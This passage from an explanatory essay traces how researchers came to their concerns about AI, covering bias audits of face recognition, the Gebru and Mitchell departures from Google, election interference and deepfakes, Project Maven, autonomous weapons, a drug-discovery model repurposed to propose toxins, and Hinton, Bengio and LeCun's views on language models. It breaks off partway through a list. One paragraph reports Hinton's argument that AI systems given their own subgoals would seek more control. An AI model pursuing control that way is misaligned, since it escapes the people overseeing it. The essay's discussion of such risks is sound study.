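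| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of a third is very bad. The overall accuracy of the three systems, between 87.9 and 93.7 percent, did not reveal this. Dark skin did not fully explain the errors, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned ones. To check whether poorer photographs from some African parliaments were responsible, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the photographs were consistently good, and the pattern remained.

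"Gender Shades" measured how accurately software guessed people's gender from photos of their faces. Buolamwini and Gebru left it to later research to measure how often software fails to detect a face, which was Buolamwini's original problem, and how often police software picks the wrong person, which was her main worry. In early 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a false facial recognition match and held him for about 30 hours, in the first known case of its kind.

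IBM invited Buolamwini to its headquarters and built a new model, and by her account all three companies improved. But she was also concerned about how accurate systems would be used. A system that recognizes everyone equally well is also better at tracking everyone, and her 2019 essay warns of racial profiling, covert mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. By then she was asking companies to pledge that nobody would use their systems for lethal purposes or for lawless policing.

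### Two accounts from inside companies

In 2017, Deborah Raji was an intern at Clarifai, a computer vision company, working on a model to flag inappropriate images for a client. She told Silicon Republic that she noticed the flagged pictures showed more people of color than white people. The model had learned to treat skin color as a clue because the pornographic pictures used as "inappropriate" training examples showed a wider range of people than the stock photographs used as "safe" ones. Raji later worked with Buolamwini on a second audit, which added systems from Amazon and Kairos. By August 2020 she was calling for more than better data, writing on Twitter that "we seriously need to stop automating such important, life-altering decisions."

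At Microsoft, Margaret Mitchell worked on software that described pictures for blind people. She told Britney Muller, in *Machine Learning Experts*, that it described white people as "people" and black people as "black people", which worried her. Then she gave it a series of photographs of a huge explosion that had injured dozens of people at an English oil depot, and it described the scene as awesome and beautiful. It had learned to link bright colors in the sky with praise because most photographs of such skies show sunsets or fireworks.

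Mitchell thought that such a model, if it could also act, would be "one hop away" from blowing up buildings because they looked beautiful that way. This is close to a standard worry about loss of control, which might have led another researcher into AI safety. Mitchell instead blamed the training data and the culture of people who gathered it without looking at it. She moved to Google in 2016 to study bias in data and founded its Ethical AI team. In her 2024 testimony to the US Senate, *Oversight of AI*, she said that the remedies for present harms and for existential risk are largely the same, because both require knowing which data produce which behavior. But TIME's *Margaret Mitchell* reports her view that AI is less powerful than many people claim and that talk of doom helps the companies selling it.

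Mitchell dates the explosion pictures to 2015, the year of Buolamwini's mask. That same year, according to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?* (2021), a software engineer named Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had filed more than 80 pictures of a Black friend under "gorillas". The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, because developers had recently begun to train image software on enormous numbers of pictures from the web and were putting it into ordinary products and free code libraries. If Buolamwini had chosen a different art project, her career might have gone quite differently, but somebody else would probably have hit a similar failure within a year or two.

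### Gebru and Google

No single biased system explains how Timnit Gebru came to AI ethics. She had worked as an engineer at Apple, and for her doctorate at Stanford she used Street View pictures of parked cars to estimate how neighborhoods vote. At the field's largest conference in 2016, she saw hardly any other Black researchers and was alarmed by who was building AI systems. The next year she and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe founded Black in AI, a group that supports Black people in the field. Who builds the systems is a different problem from how they perform, but she came to treat the two as connected.

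Gebru was at Microsoft when she and Buolamwini published *Gender Shades*, which criticized three systems, including one from Microsoft. Mitchell then hired her to help lead the team at Google. Gebru had proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet describing its contents, as electronic components do. Mitchell adapted the idea into "model cards", which report how a model performs for different groups of people. She told Muller that she wanted an ethics document that would count as a launch, because Google rewarded staff for launching things.

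In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote a paper about large language models, the kind of system that Google was then building and that later powered ChatGPT. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that these models string words together by probability without understanding them. It also warned that they pick up prejudices from the web pages they are trained on, that nobody can properly document so much text, and that training them uses a great deal of energy.

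Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked for an explanation and set out conditions, saying she would agree on a date to leave if Google could not meet them. In December 2020 the company told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant work, including research on making models more efficient, and that Gebru had submitted it without leaving time for the usual review. Google also objected to an email in which she had criticized its diversity efforts to colleagues. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. According to TIME, the company said she had violated its code of conduct.

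Whether she resigned depends partly on how one reads a single email. It is harder to dispute that Google tried to stop its own ethics researchers from publishing criticism of a technology it was developing, even if some of the company's complaints about the paper were fair.

*Gender Shades* had relied on the idea that a company will fix a problem if researchers measure it and publish embarrassing results. IBM had more or less done so. Gebru's departure suggested that this works only when the criticism is easy to act on and the company has no say over the researcher. A biased classifier needs better data, but "Stochastic Parrots" argued that companies should reconsider a whole line of products. For people who drew this lesson, the main problem was now the power of a few companies over research, and biased systems were one result of it.

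Gebru's departure mainly gave the community a reason to act on a concern it already had. In a 2019 essay, Buolamwini had blamed biased systems on the priorities and prejudices of "those who have the power to shape technology", and a researcher who tried to disguise ethics work as a product launch had presumably noticed what her employer valued. A week after leaving, Gebru attended that year's NeurIPS, the conference where she had once felt alone, and she told MIT Technology Review (2020) that it was "therapeutic" to see people support one another. In December 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute so that she and others could study AI without working for a technology company.

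### The older scholarship

A history of these incidents alone omits the field's academic roots and earlier work on bias. According to Roytburg and Miller, AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technology shape each other. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published an analysis of bias in computer systems in 1996, long before Buolamwini began her research.

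The incidents themselves are also connected to the older work. Sweeney took about half of her first names from a 2003 experiment in which employers received nearly identical résumés, and those with white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the economists who ran it, later helped prove the theorem about COMPAS. Buolamwini says the mask made her think of *Black Skin, White Masks*, Frantz Fanon's 1952 book on race and colonialism, and of film stock that manufacturers had designed to suit light skin. Friedman and Bender wrote a paper on documenting language data three years before "Stochastic Parrots" came out.

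Some of the findings were not new either. ProPublica took its method from a 2006 study of 532 men in a work-release program, which found that another risk score wrongly rated 42.7 percent of the African American men as high risk, compared with 27.7 percent of the white men. A 2012 study had reported that face recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and young people. Because this work came first, the incidents did not start the concern about discriminatory technology.

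These encounters do seem to have increased the number of people who shared the concern about bias. The 2006 study urged prisons to check their own scores, but ten years later ProPublica still found very little American research on whether such scores were racially biased. *Machine Bias* set off a dispute among statisticians and computer scientists within months. *Gender Shades* led to more than 230 articles in over 35 countries, by Buolamwini's count. Stories like the one about Buolamwini and the mask are easier to retell than error rates, and these stories were backed by data that held up.

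The scholarship probably affected how people interpreted a failure. Rana el Kaliouby, who interviewed Buolamwini for Masters of Scale, had a similar experience at her company, Affectiva, which made software to read facial expressions. A large client in China complained that the software detected no smiles on its customers' faces. Her team found that its data included too few Chinese people and that it had not been testing groups separately. She drew a lesson about training and testing, and still describes herself as an AI optimist. This one contrast is weak evidence, since el Kaliouby was running a company while Buolamwini was writing a thesis. But most engineers who meet such a failure presumably fix it and move on, and nobody asks them about it.

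## How did election interference and military contracts shape concern about misuse?

Misuse occurs when someone deliberately uses a technology in a way that does harm, whereas the companies whose software Buolamwini and Gebru tested did not want it to misread dark-skinned women's faces. People who worry about misuse often mention military uses of AI or attempts to manipulate elections.

The best-known attempt at election interference came during the 2016 US presidential campaign. The Internet Research Agency, which was closely linked to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans, apparently to help Donald Trump and deepen political divisions. In March 2018, it emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked on Trump's campaign, had secretly taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from Facebook. *He got Facebook hooked on AI*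 (Hao, 2021) describes Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, one of Facebook's directors of AI, apologizing to an audience within days of the news.

### Worried before the vote

Aviv Ovadya, an MIT graduate who had worked as an engineer at Quora and other technology companies, became known for foreseeing the 2016 fake news crisis. According to Warzel (2018), in *He Predicted the 2016 Fake News Crisis*, he dropped everything in early 2016 because "something just clicked". He realized that nothing would stop someone from exploiting the way the big platforms rewarded clicks and shares over accuracy. A few weeks before the election, he warned technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area of an "infocalypse", but the platforms' employees mostly ignored him. *Aviv Ovadya*, from the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility, also describes him as one of the few who gave warning before the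 vote.

The election therefore cannot have started Ovadya's concern, and he names no other outside event as the cause. (Warzel's profile dates the realization to early 2016 in one place and mid-2016 in another.) The election did change his audience. Few people listened at first, he told Warzel, but by early 2018 those who had been slow to take the threat seriously were more receptive. By then he also had a post at Michigan and a fellowship at Columbia.

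Renée DiResta, who studies propaganda and other online abuse, also started earlier, with vaccines. In UBC Okanagan's *Interview with Renée DiResta*, she recalls putting her first child on a preschool waiting list in San Francisco in 2013 and finding that vaccination rates at some preschools were only a little over 30 percent. State records showed a decade of decline, so she began blogging about it. After a measles outbreak in January 2015, a state legislator proposed ending "personal belief" exemptions from school vaccines. DiResta got involved and posted about it on Facebook, which then began recommending anti-vaccine groups to her. In Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Renée DiResta on Countering Disinformation, Spammers, and Scammers* (2025), she starts the story with the outbreak instead.

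The election led DiResta to a much larger subject. She researched Russian interference for the Senate, according to LAist, and joined the Stanford Internet Observatory in 2019. She had already seen recommendation software promote a campaign to someone who opposed it, so she probably found it easier than most people to believe that a foreign government could use the same platforms.

The AI researcher Dean Pomerleau comes closest to crediting the election campaign itself. Fortis (2017) reports that political falsehoods filled his Facebook feed during 2016 and seemed to be changing what readers thought of the candidates. His bet with colleagues about whether machine learning could flag such stories grew into the Fake News Challenge, a public contest that he ran with Delip Rao, the founder of an AI company. Two accounts of what he expected are hard to reconcile, although both appeared within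 a year of the events. According to Fortis, Pomerleau bet that nobody could do it. In The Register's *Roses are red, violets are blue, fake-news-detecting AI is fake news, too* (2017), published three months earlier, he says he came to the problem "naively" and thought adapting spam-detection methods would be trivial.

All three were worried before Election Day and before Cambridge Analytica was widely known. The election result and later disclosures mostly brought them listeners, colleagues and paid work. This looks more like career selection than a sudden change of belief, at least for Ovadya and DiResta.

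By 2018, Ovadya considered Russian advertisements and bots a small problem compared with what AI would soon make possible. He imagined a fake recording of a leader declaring war, convincing enough to provoke a hasty retaliation, and software that uses a person's social media to write them messages that seem to come from a friend. If anyone could do this easily, he thought, people might stop believing anything, a condition he called "reality apathy". DiResta added that a liar could deny something real just by pointing out that fakes exist.

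Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone turned some of this into advice for AI researchers in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019). They described harm that synthetic media was already doing, such as face-swapped images used to harass journalists, and looked at how other fields handle dangerous research, including when to withhold parts of it. Despite the vivid origin of his concern, Ovadya's priorities kept changing, and his more recent work, listed in Berkman Klein Center's *Aviv Ovadya*, is largely about how the public could govern AI democratically.

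### Did the interference work?

The best measurement of the Russian campaign's effect on voters came more than six years after the election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the vote, and found out afterwards how they had voted. They also collected posts that had appeared in these users' feeds, to check whether those who could have seen more Russian posts changed their minds more.

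Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post on Twitter in the eight months before the election, but exposure was concentrated among a few users. In the sample, 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. In the last month, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, along with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading to vote for Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

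Exposure to the posts had no detectable relationship with changes in people's opinions on eight political issues, or with how far apart they thought the candidates were. The central estimate was that the posts lowered Trump's vote share among these users by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a 1.15-point loss to a 0.78-point gain.

Clinton would have won the election if she had carried Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which Trump won by about 0.23, 0.72 and 0.77 points. Each voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so the top of that interval would mean a change of about 1.6 points among Twitter users. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so the change across the electorate would be roughly 0.3 points if Twitter users in those states were typical and voted at the same rate as everyone else. That is more than Trump's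 margin in Michigan but well short of his margins in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and Michigan alone would not have made Clinton president.

The study cannot prove that the posts had no effect. Exposure was not randomly assigned, and it was so concentrated among committed Republicans that the results are weak evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters. Eady and colleagues also looked only at Twitter, and left out the hacking that allegedly exposed damaging information about political opponents. They did not study Cambridge Analytica either, but they cite experiments in which targeted political advertising had effects close to zero, which makes it doubtful that the Facebook data had much effect.

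Eady and colleagues also raise the possibility that a foreign campaign can succeed through the reaction it provokes. If Americans lost faith in their elections because they heard that Russia had manipulated one, alarm about the campaign caused some of the harm that the posts themselves did not. Researchers who exaggerate their warnings about manipulation could do some of the same damage.

### The deepfakes of 2024

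By 2024 the tools that Ovadya had described in 2018 were widely available, and many people expected them to disrupt that year's elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked what had happened by going through every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI-made political content from elections around the world.

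The study found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate in California, for example, had lost his voice to laryngitis and openly used a cloned version to read out what he typed. For each of the other 39, the study estimated that making something similar without AI, such as by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Cruder fakes made without AI were also far more common, outnumbering AI fakes seven to one in one US count.

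In the most notorious case, a robocall used a copy of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reports that a street magician in New Orleans made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the stunt. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message, but using impersonators would be far more expensive at scale. Ten thousand different recordings would cost about $10,000 at the magician's price, and $3 million if an impersonator charged $300 for each.

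Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence has other gaps. A database of known deepfakes leaves out any that fooled everybody, and another list for the same elections had 133 entries. They had also predicted in earlier essays that AI would not bring a flood of effective misinformation, so they were partly judging their own forecast. But PolitiFact reached the same finding and quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. PolitiFact also reports that deepfakes seem to have increased hostility between the parties and hardened misleading views of candidates, which a count of deceptive fakes could miss.

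A year later, *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offered an explanation for why hidden deepfakes had been less common than journalists and fact-checkers expected. Influencers and political consultants mostly made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because a hidden fake could bring them legal trouble or ruin their reputations. If so, better technology alone would not change their behavior much. Better technology might matter more to a foreign government, which has less to fear from local courts.

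### Can a small effect justify a large concern?

A concern can be justified even if the event that prompted it had little measurable effect. The Russian campaign was very good evidence that a government would try to manipulate another country's voters through social media and that the platforms were not ready for it, but it was poor evidence that such attempts change votes. The clear prospect that governments would keep trying was a good reason for a researcher to start working on manipulation in 2016, but the belief that fake accounts had decided the election probably was not.

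The usual reply to studies like these is that past effects don't limit what newer systems can do. Eady and colleagues measured the effect of posts that people scrolled past. Ovadya worried about messages written for a particular reader that appear to come from someone the reader trusts, and no study of Twitter feeds from 2016 could measure their effect. Treating 2016 and 2024 as the worst that can happen would repeat the error of the flood plain managers who prepared only for the largest flood they remembered.

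Kapoor and Narayanan argue that it is hard to reach people with false content and harder to convince anyone who doesn't already want to believe it. In their view, AI does little about either problem, and the cost of making the content was never the obstacle. They add that people raised similar alarms when OpenAI developed GPT-2 in 2019, before the 2020 election, and when Meta released LLaMA in 2023, but the predicted waves of misinformation did not arrive.

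Several false alarms in a row should lower anyone's estimate of the danger. But the argument about distribution seems weaker for chatbots than for posts, since people choose to use a chatbot and may talk to it for an hour. The main question is whether a long, personal conversation can change the mind of someone whom a post would not, and counting deepfakes can't answer it. Ovadya was right about the tools and, as of 2024, wrong or early about the consequences. The magician's $1 recording is close to what Ovadya had in mind when he spoke of pressing a button, but voters mostly behaved as they had before.

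### Project Maven

In late 2017 a colleague told Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, about Project Maven, a secret contract under which Google was building AI for the US Department of Defense to use with its drones. Another employee, Liz Fong-Jones, wrote about the project on an internal blog, and many engineers feared that the military would use their work to pick out people to kill. Whittaker called the discovery "a watershed moment" in *The Great Google Revolt*, and said that the company would have crossed a significant line if nobody inside had objected. She wrote a protest letter that about 3,000 employees signed, and Google gave up the contract.

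Whittaker's doubts about AI began earlier. TIME's *Meredith Whittaker* traces them to about 2013, when she controlled some funding at Google and somebody asked her to fund a system to predict genocides. She wanted to know how the system would define a genocide, and imagined what might happen if people trusted an "intelligent" machine that had learned from sloppy data.

Maven seems to have changed her view of the remedy. She had studied the social effects of AI for years and explained the problems to colleagues, who often agreed with her. The contract convinced her that persuading them made no difference, because a company that exists to grow and make a profit would take the military's money anyway. So she began to organize the staff. In 2018 she helped lead a walkout over how Google handled accusations of sexual harassment. She left the following year and says she was forced out.

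An incident of misuse thus led her to give priority to the concentration of power. She still held that priority in February 2026, when she argued in *Reframing Impact* (2026) that the concentration of data and computing power behind today's AI is what makes it new. The report came from the AI Now Institute, which she co-founded while still at Google. She said free, open-source models do not change this, since they also need enormous amounts of data, labor and equipment. The same lesson probably explains some of her impatience with Hinton. She judges a warning partly by what a company would have to give up if it listened, and she thinks Gebru's would have forced changes to the business while Hinton's required none.

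Three years later, Gebru's departure from Google after a dispute over a research paper led her supporters to a similar conclusion. But thousands of people signed the Maven letter, and most of them presumably went back to their jobs. Whittaker already studied the effects of AI professionally and distrusted some of the company's plans for it, and both must have affected the lesson she drew from the contract.

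### The girl with the goats

Paul Scharre tells a story, which doesn't involve AI, from 2004, when he was an Army Ranger on patrol in the mountains of Afghanistan, near the border with Pakistan. A girl of five or six walked around his team's position with a few goats, glancing at them. In Burt's (2018) retelling in *Book review*, the soldiers realized she had a radio and was reporting their position to Taliban fighters. The laws of war set no minimum age for a combatant, so the soldiers could legally have shot her. When they later discussed what to do in such a situation, nobody suggested shooting her.

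Scharre opens his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None*, with this encounter. He argues that a machine designed to obey the laws of war would have killed the girl because it would not have recognized that a legal act can still be wrong. Scharre had also worked on the US military's guidelines for autonomous weapons, and the host of a talk recorded in Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018) said that Scharre's service in Iraq and Afghanistan had influenced his ideas for them. Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* reports that he told the story again and asked the audience how comfortable they felt about machines making life-and-death decisions.

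One objection to the story is that engineers could forbid a weapon to shoot children, which would make it stricter than the law. Another is that soldiers also kill people they should have spared, out of fear or anger, and a machine would feel neither. The story is more convincing as an argument about rules in general, because somebody has to think of a situation before they can write a rule for it, and few people drafting rules for a weapon would have thought of a small girl with goats and a radio.

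Scharre can't have seen the encounter as a worry about AI at first, and presumably connected it with autonomous weapons when he started to work on them. It shows why he thinks human judgment matters in war, which is a question of values, but it isn't evidence of how likely such weapons are to fail. He makes a separate argument about failure in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. There he compares armed machines with stock-trading programs, which act within milliseconds and have caused sudden "flash crashes" before any human could step in. Opposing weapons that reacted to one another at that speed might escalate into a "flash war". That would be a loss of control more than a misuse, and the argument doesn't depend on his encounter with the girl.

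### An invitation to think about weapons

In 2020 the organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to speak about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. The company's scientists had worked on such software for years, partly to keep harmful substances out of medicines. In a 2022 commentary, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use*, they wrote of its misuse, "The thought had never previously struck us." They called themselves naive and said nobody in their field learns to consider the question.

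While preparing the talk, Fabio Urbina and the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, tested the idea and found that the software could propose poisons as readily as drugs. This made them uncomfortable, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the test, and decided to go no further. They published a warning, briefed the White House's science office, and proposed limits on who can use such tools.

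Of the people discussed here, they give the clearest account of an event creating a concern. They say outright that they had no such concern before, and they put it in writing within about two years. The event was a question from people who think about weapons professionally, which they themselves did not do, and nobody had misused anything.

How much danger Urbina and Ekins uncovered is less certain. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programs had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice, and that new rules could be premature. Neither Urbina nor Ekins turned against their field, and Ekins said the tools have a lot of value, along with a "dark side" that people should consider. In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, Sam Weiss Evans is more troubled by how the two came to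 consider misuse. He argues that science neither trains researchers to think about misuse nor rewards them for it, so whether they considered it depended on luck, and the invitation came only after the company had built the software.

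## Why did the language models of 2022 and 2023 change some pioneers' minds and not others'?

Unlike Urbina and Ekins, who had never thought about misuse until somebody asked them to, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had heard warnings about AI for years by the time ChatGPT appeared. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and they all saw the same new systems. By May 2023 Hinton and Bengio were warning that AI might destroy humanity. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, has remained unworried.

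### Hinton and the joke

Hinton's earlier worries were about what people would do with AI. According to The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023), he hated the development of autonomous weapons, left a job in the US over government funding of AI, and feared that leaders such as Vladimir Putin would use AI to spread fake news. He had "always kind of ignored" the chance that AI itself could wipe people out.

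Hinton made up a joke and asked PaLM, Google's language model, why it was funny. PaLM explained it correctly. He had been telling people for years that AI would not be able to do this for a long time, so he had in effect set the test before he saw the result. That makes his surprise more informative than that of someone who is simply charmed by a chatbot. Still, it was only one joke, and PaLM had presumably learned from a lot of text in which people explain jokes.

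The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025) describes how Geoffrey Hinton thought for decades that neural networks might succeed a century later, after his death. He later expected machines to match people in 30 to 50 years, and in 2023 he shortened that estimate to between 5 and 20 years.

GPT-4 gave Hinton another reason to change his mind. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports that Hinton put the technology behind ChatGPT at 500 billion to a trillion, yet thought GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed that brains were better than the networks that imitated them. He now suspected that backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts each connection in a network according to its share of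 an error, might be a better way to learn than whatever the brain does.

This comparison is rough. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it is not surprising that it held more facts, and many of a brain's connections are used for seeing and moving. One could conclude from these numbers alone that OpenAI had built a system that was very good at storing facts.

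### The argument from digital copying

Hinton names a second moment of realization alongside the joke, in Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*. He saw how much faster neural networks can share what they learn than people can. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

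1. Digital computers follow instructions exactly, so the same trained network can run on any number of machines. This takes precisely made chips and a lot of electricity. It also makes the network "immortal", because if one machine breaks, another can load the stored strengths of its connections, known as weights.
2. A brain needs only about 30 watts because it exploits the quirks of its own hardware. But its connection strengths would be useless in any other brain, so its knowledge dies with it.
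3. People therefore have to pass on knowledge by getting a learner to imitate a teacher, which is slow.
4. Thousands of copies of a digital network can each study different data and then average the changes to their weights. Every copy then has the benefit of all the data.
5. Digital computation is therefore probably much better than biology at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

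The fourth step is simple arithmetic. Suppose N copies start with the same weights w, and the data that copy number i has studied call for a change Δᵢ. Every copy then moves to

new w = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) ÷ N

If each copy has the same amount of data, this gives the same result, for one small step, as a single machine trained on all the data. It works because a given weight has the same function in every copy. The connections in one person's brain don't correspond in this way to those in another's.

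Bengio, who uses the same argument, puts human speech at 39 bits per second. A network with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, holds 16 trillion bits. Speech would take about 13,000 years to transmit them, while a fast data-center link of 400 billion bits per second would take 40 seconds. That comparison exaggerates the gap, since students don't need to copy everything in a teacher's brain, and a listener with the right background can learn a great deal from one good sentence. But even a much smaller advantage would be enormous. Fortune (2023) quotes Hinton's image of 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns.

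None of the first four steps was new in 2022. Hinton had always known that software can be copied, and in a paper that December he discussed "mortal computation", the kind that dies with its hardware, mainly as a way to save energy. As long as he thought of neural networks as weak imitations of the brain, the ability to copy them seemed merely convenient. PaLM and GPT-4 led him to drop that assumption, and he began to find the ability to copy them frightening.

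Hinton's argument about how fast machines learn doesn't explain why they would harm anyone. For that, he relies on a separate claim, which Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton expects that somebody will eventually let AI systems set their own subgoals, and he argues that gaining more control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose. He told The Spectator that a baby who keeps dropping a spoon so that his mother will pick it up has already discovered that control is useful.

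Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who appeared with Hinton at a University of Toronto event, called his warning about extinction "an interesting thought experiment". Information Age reported that her own anxiety about AI began in 2018 with the Cambridge Analytica scandal. She spoke mostly about what people should do with the technology.

### Bengio and the missing piece

Stuart Russell's book did not change Bengio's course in 2019, mainly because Bengio expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries. That expectation also gave him a reason not to work on safety, since AI that far off would probably be quite unlike existing systems and nobody could design safeguards for it yet.

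Bengio thought neural networks lacked deliberate reasoning, which psychologists call "system 2" to distinguish it from quick intuition, or "system 1". The networks were good at intuition, and he had spent nearly a decade trying to give them deliberate reasoning. At first he found odd cases of incoherence in ChatGPT, as his theory predicted, but its command of language soon impressed him more. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data.

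Larger models had just closed part of the gap, and Bengio had also been working for over two years on a training method that he hoped would close the rest. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the same range as a 95 percent interval and puts his old estimate at 20 to 100 years, so the exact figures are probably not very reliable. Either way, he now thought human-level AI would very likely arrive within a couple of decades, so his reason for putting off safety work no longer held.

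He was now also concerned about misuse. He realized that anyone could cheaply turn a harmless chatbot to malicious ends, or into an agent that pursued goals on the internet.

Bengio writes that he had not fully digested what Russell's arguments meant for him emotionally. In 2023 his 20-month-old grandson was constantly on his mind. He told TIME that the experience was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb. Bengio's new forecast put the danger within the boy's childhood or early adulthood, though having a grandchild is not evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. He seems to have learned from evidence first and then felt something close to moral shock.

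Bengio also said that he and Hinton reached similar conclusions "without talking to each other". This is probably true of their forecasts. But in his essay he credits a talk Hinton gave in May 2023 with explaining why human-level AI would quickly become superhuman, so his alarm was not entirely independent of Hinton's.

### LeCun and the physical world

The success of language models surprised LeCun too. He had argued for years that networks should learn by predicting missing or future parts of their data. He had spent at least a decade trying this with video, hoping that a network able to predict what happens next would learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) describe his surprise that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text, when video had turned out to be much harder.

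LeCun concluded that text is unusually easy to predict. The number of possible next words is finite, so a network can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the details in a frame are unpredictable. He thinks an intelligent system has to ignore such details and predict something more abstract, as physicists do when they calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. The method he favors trains one network to summarize what it observes and another to predict in terms of those summaries.

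He also wants AI to have a "world model", which predicts how a possible action would change the current state of the world. A system with a good world model could plan by simulating possible actions. He says a pure language model writes one word after another without searching for a solution, and can't reliably predict the results of its actions. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that such systems "fool us into thinking they are smart because they manipulate language". At an earlier seminar, according to PPC Land, he asked where his self-driving car and domestic robot were.

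His most mathematical objection appears in posts reproduced in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese wiki page. Let e be the chance that any one token, a word or piece of a word, takes an answer off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being right, and one of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1 percent chance. Training can lower the error rate, but LeCun argued that it cannot remove the problem.

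The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but examines whether the second assumption holds for models that work with a checker. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and the model gets each step wrong 10 percent of the time. Without checks, it has practically no chance of finishing correctly. If a checker catches every wrong step and the model tries again, it should finish after about 1,111 attempts in total across all steps. LeCun agrees that models can generate many candidates and pick the best, but he calls this a "very primitive" kind of search and says that these are no longer pure language models. His formula was therefore a better criticism of ChatGPT in 2022 than of the systems that followed it.

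LeCun often compares language models with small children. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports that a person would need half a million years to read the text that a modern model trains on. A four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours. But at the rate LeCun uses, about 2 million bytes a second, the child's eyes would have sent the brain some 115 trillion bytes, which he says is more than the model gets. One reply is that what a child sees barely changes from one moment to the next. Another is that people born blind learn to reason perfectly well without any visual data.

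LeCun left Meta in November 2025, when the company was pursuing "superintelligence" through language models, according to Quartz. His own company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to build world models. He now stands to gain financially if he is right, but he made the same case when his employer had the opposite interest, so money is unlikely to be the source of his view.

### The same surprise, two explanations

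When a machine does something years earlier than expected, either machines are more capable or the task is easier than people thought. Hinton and Bengio mostly drew the first conclusion from the language models of 2022 and 2023, while LeCun drew the second. Hinton had treated explaining a joke as a sign of real understanding, and Bengio had a short, shrinking list of abilities that machines still lacked. LeCun had been trying to teach machines about the physical world, and a fluent chatbot made little difference to that problem.

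LeCun's and Bengio's forecasts are closer than their tone suggests. LeCun told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. In April 2026 he said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path. That is compatible with much of Bengio's forecast range of 2028 to 2043.

A formula from Bengio's FAQ helps to locate the rest of the disagreement. It asks people for four probabilities:

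- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
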